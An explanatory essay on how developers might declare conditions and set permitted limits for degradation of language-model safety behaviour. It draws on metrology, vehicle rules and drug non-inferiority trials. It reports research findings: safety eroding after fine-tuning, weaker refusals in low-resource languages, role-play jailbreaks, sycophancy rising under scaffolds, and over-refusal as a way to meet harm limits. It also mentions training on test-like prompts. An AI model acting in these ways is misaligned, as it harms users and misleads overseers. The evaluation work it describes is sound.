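Customers often fine-tune a model on their own data, and the developer's test results then describe a model they no longer use. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on five harmless datasets, including school maths problems and science questions. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts.

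Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes, then less common. By the end, Llama 3.2 1B was on average more harmful than before training, two larger models were about as harmful as before, and Qwen3 4B was safer. Fine-tuning on innocent data therefore doesn't always erode safety, but four small models are too few to show how often it does.

Some of the apparent damage came from errors by the judge model. Models trained to answer with a single letter or word answered harmful prompts the same way, and the judge called many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up shifted the measured safety, so a test of one fine-tuned copy is weak evidence about another.

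Harmful training data can do damage that a narrow test misses. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes a small model that reads both text and images and was trained on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. A judge then scored its replies to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment. In the version with the lightest training, the average was 1.2 for questions in text alone and 39.1 for questions with a picture. A developer who had tested only with text would have seen almost no change. These are average scores for the worst of three replies, so they don't convert into failure rates.

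### Across languages

For the wholesaler in Lucknow, the most obvious change is language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compares how often models refuse harmful prompts in 23 languages. Averaged over several model families, the refusal rate was 87.9% in languages with plenty of training text, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in languages with little, which is 44 points below the first group. Even in the last group, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the models may have recognised the harm without acting on it.

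A missing refusal should not automatically count as harmful help, because the answer may be of no use to the person asking. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) puts the same harmful requests to open models in English and Somali. Three models refused less often in Somali, but they answered mostly with text that was incoherent, off the subject or in another language.

A model can also look safer because it is less competent. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) covers jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in a long role-play. Qwen2.5 7B refused these 40 points more often in Hindi than in English. Even the replies that weren't refusals were less harmful outside English, which suggests that the model had trouble following the role-play. If so, the extra safety could disappear as its Hindi improves.

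Some models' safety behaviour hardly changes between conditions. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language configurations. Models can also differ widely within a single experiment. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), when ten models answered harmful requests in seven languages without calling a tool, 2.0% of the answers were harmful. Qwen 3.5 27B gave no such answers in any language, while Gemma 4 31B gave them in 24.5% of cases in Igbo.

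### Opposite changes behind one average

A buyer might still want a single safety score for each model, averaged over benchmarks and scaffolds. Gringras estimated how consistent such scores would be with other benchmarks and scaffolds, using a measure called composite reliability, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models rather than from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds used.

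The estimate was 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variation would reflect the models themselves. But just five models had complete data, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so a ranking by average score could be anywhere from worthless to quite good. A single score may still be useful, but these data give no good reason to base a release on one. Even with twice as many scaffolds and three times as many benchmarks, the projected reliability would be only 0.51.

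Averaging over models hides even more. The table shows the percentage-point change in safe answers compared with direct use, so a minus sign means degradation. The first three columns of figures combine the benchmarks.

| Model | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
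| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no valid data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy items, map-reduce changed the average over five models by only 0.4 points, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The sub-questions may be part of the reason. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in half of its sets of sub-questions and Llama 4 in about a quarter, and sycophantic answers were more common where this happened. Gringras noticed the pattern only afterwards, so another experiment would be needed to establish the cause.

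Customers encounter the failures of the particular model a developer releases, which an average across models may not predict. Under map-reduce, the average sycophancy failure rate barely changed, but Opus's rose from 51% to 68%.

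## Declaring the conditions the limit covers

A limit on how much safety behaviour may degrade means little until the developer lists the conditions it covers, because the behaviour can change greatly between conditions. Makers of measuring instruments have long had the same problem. A scale that weighs accurately in a laboratory may be less accurate in a cold warehouse, so its buyer needs to know the lowest temperature at which it is still accurate enough.

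### Operating conditions for instruments

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the international vocabulary of metrology, which defines an influence quantity as something that affects a measurement without being the thing measured, such as temperature when a shopkeeper weighs rice. Rated operating conditions are those a user must keep to for the instrument to perform as designed, and they generally include an interval for each influence quantity. Reference operating conditions (entry 4.11) are those in which a laboratory evaluates the instrument or compares results, and they are usually narrower than the rated conditions. For an AI system, the declared conditions correspond to the rated operating conditions, and the reference condition corresponds to the reference operating conditions.

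Degradation also has a counterpart in JCGM's entry 4.22, *variation due to an influence quantity*, which is the difference between two readings of the same measured value when an influence quantity changes from one value to another. If a scale reads 10.000 kg for a 10 kg weight at 20 °C and 10.005 kg at 35 °C, the variation is 5 g. Using the same weight both times corresponds to giving a model the same test prompts in both conditions.

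These definitions come from the third edition, published in 2008. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee agreed in January to put a fourth edition to a vote of its member organisations and to consider only editorial comments before publication. Voting on the draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026, and the new edition does not appear to be out yet. The draft keeps entries for reference and rated operating conditions but has none for the variation due to an influence quantity, which JCGM (2023) had called redundant in an earlier draft. A developer can still use the idea but should define it rather than rely on the name.

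The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) applies these ideas in its model rules for weighing instruments, which date from 2006 and which NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists as under revision. For example, a shop scale in OIML's "medium accuracy" class might weigh up to 15 kg in steps of 5 g. When an inspector first verifies it, the error may be at most 2.5 g for loads up to 2.5 kg, 5 g up to 10 kg, and 7.5 g above that. The permitted errors double once the scale is in service. The scale must stay within them from −10 °C to +40 °C, unless the manufacturer marks another range on it, which for this class must span at least 30 °C. OIML also limits the change itself, so the reading of the empty scale may shift by no more than one 5 g step when the temperature changes by 5 °C. An AI specification can likewise limit the failure rate, the degradation or both.

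OIML also sets rules for scales used outside their declared conditions. A scale with an automatic tilt sensor must switch off its display or give an alarm when it tilts too far, and it must stop printing and transmitting weights. A developer could similarly have the software reject requests in languages the specification doesn't cover.

Two features of these rules are harder to copy for an AI assistant. OIML generally tests one influence at a time and keeps the others close to normal, so a scale could pass in the cold and on low voltage without being tested under both together. An assistant's safety behaviour may well degrade more when it works in Hindi with e-mail access than tests of each change alone would suggest. OIML also accepts some untested models of scale if their capacity lies between those of two tested ones. A developer who has tested English and Hindi can't make the same argument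 for a third language, because languages can't be ordered the way capacities can.

### A weighted list of contexts

The simplest way to declare conditions for an AI system is to list the contexts in which it will run, with the share of use expected in each. For the wholesaler in Lucknow, the list might look like this (the failure rates are invented):

| Context | Share of requests | Failure rate |
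|---|---|---|
| Chat in Hindi | 60% | 2% |
| Chat in English | 30% | 1% |
| Tasks that use e-mail | 10% | 12% |

The average failure rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.7%. A weighted list suits a developer who cares about the total number of failures, because it gives common situations more weight than rare ones.

The list leaves out anything its author did not think of. If customers start sending voice messages, the list will have no weight or failure rate for them. Each entry also covers cases that may differ in risk. "Chat in Hindi" includes messages in Devanagari and in Latin letters, and the 2% would change if one were riskier and became more common. The average also doesn't show the 12% for e-mail, so a developer who wants to protect people in every context has to set a limit for each context.

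### Ranges of measurable parameters

Makers of automated vehicles declare an operational design domain, the conditions they designed the driving system to work in. It may cover the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. A system for traffic jams, for example, might work only on motorways, in daylight and below 60 km/h. Outside those limits, it must not start or, if it is already running, must hand control back safely.

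For a language model, suitable parameters include the length of the conversation, the number of tools, the size of the documents it reads and the reasoning effort. Software can check all of these before passing on a request, so the boundary is easy to enforce. Setting a range for each parameter also covers combinations that nobody listed individually.

A range doesn't specify how often each case inside it occurs, so it can't yield an average failure rate. The developer has to either meet the limit everywhere in the range or add weights for the cases. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the failure rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 52 points over a modest-looking range of 0 to 20 earlier tasks in the session, and most of the drop came with the first task. Behaviour can therefore change sharply between neighbouring settings, so good results at two points are weak evidence about the points between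 them.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five parameters with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. A developer could instead test a random sample and make a claim about most combinations, which requires a statistical tolerance interval.

Other conditions, such as the wording of a critic's instructions, have no useful scale, so the specification has to quote the exact text or refer to a fixed version of it.

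### Every distribution within a stated distance

A developer who knows the contexts but not their future proportions can declare a whole family of mixtures. In distributionally robust evaluation, the developer starts from the mixture in the test and asks how high the failure rate could rise under any mixture within a stated distance of it:

F_worst = max Σ q(x) · r(x), over all mixtures q with D(q, p) ≤ d.

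Here p is the mixture in the test, r(x) is the failure rate for cases of type x, D measures the distance between two mixtures, and d is the largest distance the specification covers.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, use a version that is fairly easy to picture. The user chooses a share s of the test cases, and the method finds the part of the data, of that size, on which the model does worst:

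R_s = max_h (1/s) · E[h(W,Z) · μ(W,Z)], subject to E[h(W,Z) | Z] = s.

The variables W may shift, while the variables Z keep their original distribution. μ is the average loss for given values of W and Z, which is the failure rate if each failure counts as 1. The function h, between 0 and 1, gives the fraction of cases with those values that go into the worst part. Choosing a share s is equivalent to letting any type of case become up to 1/s times as common as it was in the test. If s is one half, any type can at most double in frequency.

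In the Lucknow example, doubling the share of e-mail tasks brings it to 20%. In the worst mixture, the other 80% is chat in Hindi, which fails more often than chat in English. The failure rate is then 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4.0%, compared with 2.7% in the original mixture.

Holding Z fixed lets a developer ask narrower questions. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors changed the way they ordered a test for the same patients. The part of the data where the model performed worst had a very different age distribution when they let the whole patient population shift, but not when they let only the test orders shift. In Lucknow, the developer could keep the mix of languages fixed and vary the share of e-mail tasks within each language.

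The method has to estimate μ from data, which is difficult when W and Z contain many variables. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore developed an estimator that corrects for part of the resulting error. They suggest that a developer could use the worst group the method finds in a "warning label" for users. But like any reweighting of old test results, the method can't cover situations missing from the data, a new scaffold, or a new refusal policy.

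The hardest part is choosing the distance, which Subbaswamy and colleagues leave to the user. Suppose the limit in Lucknow is 5%. If the specification lets each context's share of tasks double, the assistant's worst-case failure rate is 4.0%, which meets the limit. The rate reaches exactly 5% at a factor of three and exceeds the limit at a factor of four (6.0%). The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one factor over another. At a factor of ten, the worst mixture consists entirely of e-mail tasks and the failure rate is 12%, so a limit on each separate context would be just as strict and much easier to explain.

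The worst-case failure rate also depends on how finely the developer divides the cases. If no type of case can become more than twice as common, the overall failure rate can at most double, to 5.4%. With only three contexts, the worst case was 4.0%. With a division fine enough to separate out individual prompts that reliably fail, it could approach 5.4%, which is over the limit.

Past records are probably the best guide to how large the distance should be. If the share of e-mail tasks has varied between 5% and 20% among similar customers, a factor of two from a starting point of 10% covers all of them. The next customer may fall outside that range, but others can check the reason for choosing the factor. The three methods also work well together. Ranges can set the outer boundary, a weighted list can describe the expected use inside it, and a distance can allow for error in the weights.

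### A conformance claim, part by part

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) proposes a format for the claims that regulators might require from companies that deploy AI. The format has eight parts and is built around a weighted list. In the table below, the values for the threshold and the two error levels come from deVadoss's simulations, and the other examples are invented.

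| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration, a | The model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, with a digest (a code computed from them) as identification | The assistant as installed in Lucknow |
| Declared mixture, q̂ | The share of use in each context | 60% Hindi chat, 30% English chat, 10% e-mail |
| Threshold, τ | The value that the average failure rate must stay below | 5% |
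| Certification level, α | The largest acceptable chance of certifying a system that doesn't meet the threshold | 2.5% |
| Monitoring level, β | The error level for the alarm after release, in effect the tolerated chance of a false alarm | 5% |
| Horizon, H | The number of cases after which the claim expires | 100,000 requests |
| Fallback, π_f | What takes over when the claim ends | An employee answers |
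| Permissible policies, Π | The rules of action the system may follow | It drafts e-mails, and a person sends them |

The company claims that this configuration's failure rate, averaged over the declared mixture, is below the threshold. A fresh test has to support the claim before release. The claim ends, and the fallback takes over, if the monitoring raises an alarm, the configuration no longer matches the digest, or the horizon passes.

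This claim answers most of the seven questions a specification has to settle, including how long the result is valid, which hardly any robustness claims state. It has no reference condition, so it limits the failure rate and not the degradation. It also doesn't identify the judge, although a stricter judge could turn a pass into a fail.

Tying the claim to a digest prevents a company from testing one version and selling another, but it is very strict. deVadoss would count any change to the configuration as a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act, so correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt could require a new assessment. A developer that edits its prompts every week would need a list of harmless changes and evidence that they are harmless.

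### When the declared mixture is wrong

The declared mixture is a forecast, so it will be at least slightly wrong. deVadoss proves a simple bound on how much this matters. The measure of error is the total variation distance, which is the share of traffic that one would have to move between contexts to turn the declared mixture into the true one:

TV = ½ Σ |q̂_c − q*_c|,

where q̂_c is the declared share of context c and q*_c is its true share. If p_c is the failure rate in context c, the error in the average failure rate is

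Σ (q̂_c − q*_c) · p_c.

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the differences between them add up to 0. One can therefore subtract the same number from every p_c without changing the sum. Subtract the midpoint between the highest and lowest failure rates. Every p_c is then within half the spread of zero, so the whole sum can't exceed half the spread times Σ |q̂_c − q*_c|, which is twice the distance. This gives

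error ≤ TV × (p_max − p_min).

Put less formally, the worst that can happen is that all the misplaced traffic moves from the safest context to the least safe one.

The Lucknow example has failure rates from 1% to 12%, so with a distance of 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 percentage points. The error reaches this maximum if a tenth of all requests turn out to be e-mail tasks instead of English chat. The true average is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.8%, compared with 2.7% for the declared mixture. To allow for an error of up to this size, a developer with a limit of 5% should aim for no more than 3.9% on the declared mixture, before adding a margin for measurement uncertainty.

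The bound also shows that the mixture hardly matters when rates are similar across contexts. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rates in nine language configurations differed by at most 2.1 points, so even a completely wrong forecast of the language mixture would shift its average by no more than that. Llama 3.1 8B had a 52-point spread over the length of a session, so a distance of 0.1 could shift its average by 5.2 points. But the spread comes from measured rates, so the bound will be too low if the test underestimates how badly the model does in its worst context.

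A company also has a reason to deliberately misstate the mixture, since a list weighted towards easy contexts is easier to pass. deVadoss proposes a penalty based on how far the declared shares differ from observed traffic. Each request is scored by subtracting 1 from the declared share of the context that occurred and 0 from the others, then adding up the squares of the results. On average, this score is lowest when the declared shares match the true ones. A company that can gain at most V from certification, and whose penalty is λ times the average score, will not let the distance between the declared and true shares exceed ½√(CV/λ), where C is the number of contexts.

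deVadoss tried this out on 500 simulated deployments with eight contexts each and failure rates from 1% to 12%. All of deVadoss's numerical results are synthetic, and no language model took part. Among the 421 deployments whose true average was above the 5% threshold, the chance of certification was 45.7% without a penalty. It was 0.2% when λ was ten times V, about the same as with honest declarations.

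The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulation suggests. For eight contexts and that penalty, the formula allows a distance of up to 0.45, which could hide 4.9 points of failure. The average distance in the simulation was 0.009. No finite penalty makes companies perfectly honest, because a slight exaggeration gains a company more than the penalty takes away. The penalty works only if someone other than the company, such as a cloud provider or an app store, can see how people use the product.

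### Untested traffic and small groups

The transfer bound is of little help if some of the traffic comes from an untested context, because the failure rate there could be anything up to 100%. Suppose a tenth of the wholesaler's requests switch from English chat to voice messages, which haven't been tested. The spread is now up to 99 points, so the error could be 9.9 points, and the average failure rate could rise from 2.7% to 12.6%. To be sure of staying within 5%, the developer would have to keep voice messages below about 2.3% of traffic.

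A failure rate of 100% is unlikely, and a developer may have good reasons to assume a lower maximum. The specification should then state that assumption, and more tests in Hindi and English won't make it any safer. deVadoss cites a related result from an earlier preprint, without repeating the proof, that worst-case regret is at least half the untested share of traffic, however precisely the developer has tested the rest. Regret here means the loss compared with the best decision possible with full knowledge. A developer can avoid the problem by testing voice messages or by blocking them.

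Failures in a small group can go unnoticed even when the test includes that group. deVadoss considers a group that makes up 1% of traffic, for which the system fails in 15% of cases, compared with 2% for everyone else. The average failure rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 15% = 2.13%, well below the 5% threshold. A test of 400 random cases allows at most 11 failures, and the system passes it 84.9% of the time. A larger test makes a pass more likely, and practically certain with 1,600 cases, because the average is below the threshold and the test measures only the average. The group has to be fairly large to put the result at risk. The system passes the 400-case test 62.8% of the time if the group makes up 5% of traffic, and 4.2% of the time if it makes up 20%.

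deVadoss concludes that an ordinary test of the average is no evidence at all about a small group. That is slightly too strong. A group with 10% of the traffic would contribute about 40 of the 400 cases, and at a failure rate of 15% about six of them would fail, which anyone who broke down the results by group would notice. Good results would prove much less. Even 40 cases without a failure would not show that the group meets the 5% threshold, since at this level of confidence that takes at least 72.

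To have an 80% chance of certifying a group whose true failure rate is 2%, a tester needs 312 cases from that group. If the group makes up 1% of traffic and the tester takes cases as they come, the whole test needs about 31,200 cases. If the tester knows in advance how to recognise the group, 312 suitable prompts are enough. This is a good reason to name the important groups in the declared conditions before testing starts. Testing the wholesaler's three contexts separately would take 936 cases, and the e-mail tasks, which have a failure rate of 12%, would almost certainly fail their test.

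## Choosing how much degradation to allow

After the developer in the Lucknow example declares Hindi chat, English chat and e-mail tasks as its conditions, it still has to decide how many failures to accept in them. It can't settle this with statistics. Even the suitability filter of Pouget and colleagues works only once someone has supplied the margin. The developer needs a suitable form for the limit and a number it can defend.

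### Caps, rises and ratios

The simplest limit is a cap on the failure rate, such as 5% in every declared condition. A developer can also limit degradation, either as a rise in percentage points or as a ratio to the reference rate. These forms often disagree, as three invented assistants show:

| Assistant | Reference condition | New condition | Cap of 5% | Rise of at most 2 points | At most twice the reference rate |
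|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.05% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B | 0.5% | 4.5% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | 10% | 11.5% | Fail | Pass | Pass |

B stays under the cap even though it fails nine times as often as before, which clearly shows that something has gone wrong. C stays within the permitted rise because it was already bad in the reference condition. A exceeds the permitted ratio because of just four extra failures in 10,000 cases.

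Ratios are least reliable when the reference rate is near zero. If it is exactly zero, a single failure in the new condition is an infinite increase. Chance also has a large effect on the ratio. Suppose an assistant's true failure rate is 0.5% in both conditions and the developer runs 300 cases in each. About a third of the time, the developer will see more than 1.5 times as many failures in the new condition as in the reference. A rise of more than two percentage points would almost never appear by chance in the same test.

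But a ratio works better when the general level of risk changes. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, explains why. A drug that always cuts the rate of bad outcomes by a quarter lowers it from 80% to 60% in one group of patients and from 20% to 15% in another. If researchers applied a 20-point margin from the first group to the second, a useless drug could pass. An AI developer would have the same problem with a two-point margin chosen when its assistant failed in 10% of cases. If a later version fails in only 0.1%, the old margin lets the rate rise to 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

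Medical laboratories combine the two forms. Their allowable total error is the largest permitted difference between a reported result and the true value, from all causes combined. US proficiency rules accept a blood glucose result within 8% or 6 mg/dL of the target, whichever is greater, so the fixed allowance applies at low values, where 8% would be unreasonably strict. A developer could similarly permit a rise of half the reference rate or 0.1 percentage points, whichever is greater, and add a cap of 5%. This rule would pass A and reject B and C, which seems right.

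### Larger shifts and smaller groups

A developer might also allow more degradation the further conditions move from those in the test. OIML's limit for an empty shop scale works roughly like this, with one 5 g step for a temperature change of 5 °C. For the assistant in Lucknow, the permitted rise in the average failure rate could be

0.5 + 4d percentage points,

where d is the total variation distance between the tested mixture of requests and the actual one. If a tenth of requests move from English chat to e-mail, the rule permits a rise of 0.9 points. The actual rise is 1.1, so the assistant fails.

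Such a curve with a slope of 11 would never reject a change in the mixture alone, because deVadoss's bound already limits the resulting rise in the Lucknow average to 11d points. The distance also has to track difficulty. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, most of Llama 3.1 8B's improvement came with the first earlier task, so a straight line over the number of tasks would fit very badly.

A curve can also be unfair, because it gives the weakest protection to the people who differ most from the test population, such as speakers of languages with little training text. A separate cap for each group prevents this. Some developers might prefer to set a ratio between groups, which has a precedent in US employment practice. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that a selection process is unfair if any group's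 selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The paper points out that the threshold comes from legal tradition and that no evidence favours 80% over 70% or 90%.

The 80% rule would be dangerous if a developer applied it to the rate of safe answers. An assistant that answers safely in 99% of English cases and 80% of Hindi ones would pass, since 80 is about 81% of 99, even though it fails twenty times as often in Hindi.

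With a separate cap of 5% for each group, the failure rate could still rise to 5% in every group at once, so the developer may also want a lower cap on the average. Many small groups also make it hard for a good system to pass. If its chance of passing is 80% in each group, as with 312 cases per group and a true failure rate of 2%, its chance of passing in all of them is 51% with three groups and about 1% with twenty, provided the results are independent. It is better to choose a few groups that give a specific reason for concern, or to run much larger tests.

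### From extra failures to harm

The most direct way to justify a permitted rise in the failure rate is to work out how many extra failures it allows. A rise of 0.2 percentage points on a million relevant cases means 2,000 more failures. Only cases where the failure could occur are relevant, so setting a limit on harmful replies requires estimating the number of harmful requests rather than total traffic.

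Whether 2,000 failures are acceptable depends on their consequences. The wholesaler would lose some money if the assistant revealed a discount 2,000 times, but might go out of business if it sent customers' bank details to strangers that often.

A developer can also start from the harm and work backwards:

permitted rise = H / (N · s),

where H is the largest acceptable number of extra serious incidents in a year, N is the number of relevant cases, and s is the share of failures that lead to a serious incident. With 50 incidents, a million cases and a share of 1%, the permitted rise is 0.5 points.

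The developer will rarely know s that well. If s could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, the permitted rise could be anywhere from 5 points down to 0.25. Wilson and colleagues recommend that evaluators state this uncertainty as a range and say how strong the evidence for it is. In their review of fairness evaluations for hiring tools, 75% of results had no estimate of variability. Until the developer knows more about s, the cautious choice is the low end of the range, 0.25 points.

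The formula also makes the limit stricter as a product becomes more popular. With ten times as many cases, the rate of harm per case may rise only a tenth as much. A fixed rate per case is probably reasonable for harms that fall on the user, such as bad advice about a tax return, because each user's risk is no greater when there are more users. The total matters more for harms to other people, such as help with fraud.

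Multiplying averages works poorly for the worst outcomes. If one failure could contribute to thousands of deaths, the permitted rate may be too low for any practical test to verify, and the developer will need safeguards that don't depend on the model's behaviour.

### Comparison with the alternative

A failure rate that looks bad may still be better than what would happen without the system. If the wholesaler switched off the assistant, an employee would answer the customers, and employees also reveal confidential discounts. If they do this in 1.5% of relevant cases, 1.5% is a natural cap on the assistant's failure rate. To make the comparison fair, the same judge should grade both on the same cases.

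The total number of failures could still increase. An assistant is cheap to run, so it might answer 10,000 such questions where employees answered 1,000. At a failure rate of 1%, it would reveal discounts 100 times, compared with 15 for the employees. A trick that works on one copy of an assistant will also probably work on all of them, whereas employees make different mistakes from one another.

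Vehicle regulators rely heavily on comparisons with people. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles use accident data to suggest an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation. A million vehicles that each ran for an hour a day could meet this criterion with about 37 deaths a year.

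The vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is tolerable, from the validation target, which defines how much testing is needed to show that a vehicle meets the criterion. Keeping them separate makes it harder for a manufacturer to relax the criterion just because testing is expensive.

AI developers have no equivalent of accident statistics for most of the behaviour they want to limit. Nobody routinely records how often office workers exceed their instructions or leave obstacles out of a progress report, so a developer who wants to use human performance as a benchmark will usually have to measure it.

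### Margins from medicine

Drug regulators have a well-developed method for deciding how much worse a new treatment may be than an old one. They need it when an effective drug already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Researchers then compare the two drugs in a non-inferiority trial, where they try to show that the new one is not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

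FDA sets this margin in two steps. M1 is the whole effect of the old drug compared with a placebo, estimated cautiously from earlier trials. M2 is the largest part of that effect that doctors would accept losing. For example, earlier trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, showed that it lowered the death rate after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower end was 2.1. FDA took 2.1 points as M1. It required a new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The new drug, reteplase, met this margin and won approval.

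For an AI system, M1 would be the difference that its safety measures make in the condition under test. A developer can measure this directly by running the same model without them, since a harmful answer in a laboratory test hurts no patient. If the model fails in 52% of cases in some language without its safety measures and in 50% with them, M1 is two points. With a margin of five points, an assistant would then pass even if its safety measures had stopped working completely.

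M1 gives only a ceiling. If safety measures lower the failure rate from 60% to 1%, half of the effect is 29.5 points, which is far too much to give up. The European regulator's draft, EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), warns that a large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable, and that taking a fraction of the effect doesn't clinically justify a margin unless someone considers what the loss means for patients. The draft also covers side effects, which FDA's guidance leaves out. It bases the margin for them on an acceptable increase in risk, which is much closer to what an AI developer needs.

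According to FDA, researchers often set the margin at half of M1, partly because preserving more of the effect would require impractically large trials. EMA is stricter and says that if no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, the company should admit this instead of choosing a margin it can meet. AI developers have less excuse than drug companies for a loose margin, because running another thousand test prompts costs far less than enrolling another thousand patients.

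Medical laboratories have had a similar debate about allowable total error. At a 2014 conference in Milan, European specialists agreed on three possible bases for setting the limit: the effect of errors on patients, the natural variation in the body of the substance being measured, and the best performance that current methods can achieve. The last is the weakest because it accepts whatever laboratories can already do.

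Copying a number from another field would make little sense. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that trials supporting approval used margins of 5 to 20 percent for how much less effective a new drug could be than an existing one. Many of the applications it reviewed were for drugs against infections, where treatment often has a very large effect. Doctors can also weigh a loss of effectiveness against a drug's other benefits for the same patient, whereas a fraud victim gets no offsetting benefit when an assistant helps the person defrauding them.

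### Erosion across versions

Even a well-chosen margin can allow large degradation over several releases if the developer compares each release only with the one before it. Suppose an assistant starts with a failure rate of 1%, and each new version's rate may be up to two percentage points higher than the last. After five releases the rate could be 11%, even though every version passed. If each version could instead fail up to 1.5 times as often as the last, the rate could reach 7.6%.

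Drug researchers call this biocreep. GAO describes the fear that successive drugs, each compared with the one before, could become less effective until they are no better than a placebo. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) reported that GAO's review found no evidence that this had happened. Such a rule allows erosion but doesn't make it inevitable, since new drugs can also be better than old ones.

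How much a margin protects against erosion depends on what people submit for testing. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins of 174 trials and simulated how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the old one. When they assumed that 69% of new treatments were worse, 56% of those that passed were worse in the median trial. When they assumed that only half were worse, the share among those that passed averaged 36% across trials. New AI models may well be safer than their predecessors on average, because developers work on safety between releases. Changes made to save money, such as a cheaper scaffold, may more often reduce safety.

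The remedy is to keep the reference fixed. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends comparing every new antibiotic in a network of trials with the same high-quality drug. If the developer compares every version of the assistant with the original, the limit stays at 3% regardless of the number of releases. This requires keeping the original model and rerunning it whenever the test or the judge changes, because its old score will no longer be comparable. If a later version is much safer, the developer can adopt it as a stricter reference, but should never replace the reference with a less safe version.

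For example, if OpenAI uses its November models, which are already somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks, as the baseline for its next release and accepts another loss, the two losses will add up.

Medical devices that use AI already have rules for repeated updates. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get future changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. It also sets acceptance criteria beforehand, and a change that can't meet them needs a new submission (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

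US law also fixes a reference for some new devices. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, FDA requires the new device to be compared with the version from before any changes under the plan. Updates to the existing device therefore can't gradually lower the standard for competitors. But the new device can itself become the reference for a later one, so the standard could still fall somewhat from one product to the next.

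### Objections to setting a number

Some people will reasonably be uncomfortable with a permitted rise of 0.2 points, because it seems to give a company permission to harm 2,000 people. But leaving out the number doesn't prevent the harm. A developer that releases an imperfect system has accepted some failures, and without a stated limit nobody else can see how many. Because the limit is a maximum rather than a target, a specification could also require the developer to fix problems that are easy to fix, even when the system is well within the limit. British safety law similarly requires employers, in general, to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

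The objection is stronger when the developer earns the money and other people suffer the failures. Such a company will tend to choose a large margin. EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives about margins, and an AI developer could consult customers and the people its failures would probably harm. For a few kinds of failure, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, a developer may reasonably decline to set any acceptable number and treat each instance as a defect to fix.

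Another objection is that people work towards whatever number decides the outcome. If 5% passes and 5.1% fails, a developer may stop improving the assistant at 4.9%, or train it on prompts that closely resemble the test. Fresh, secret test cases make it harder to train for the test, and publishing the measured rate along with the verdict gives the developer some reason to do better than 4.9%. The developer also has to set the limit before seeing the results. EMA strongly discourages changing a margin later because it is hard for a company to prove that the data didn't influence the change.

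A sharp threshold can also seem arbitrary, so FDA treats its two margins differently. It insists on M1, since a drug that misses it may not work at all, but it may accept a drug that narrowly misses M2, such as one shown to keep 48% of the old drug's effect instead of 50%. A developer could similarly set a firm outer limit and a stricter inner one, and explain in writing whenever it releases a system that falls between them.

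### A second limit for over-refusal

The easiest way to meet a limit on harmful replies is to refuse more requests, so the specification also needs a limit on over-refusal.

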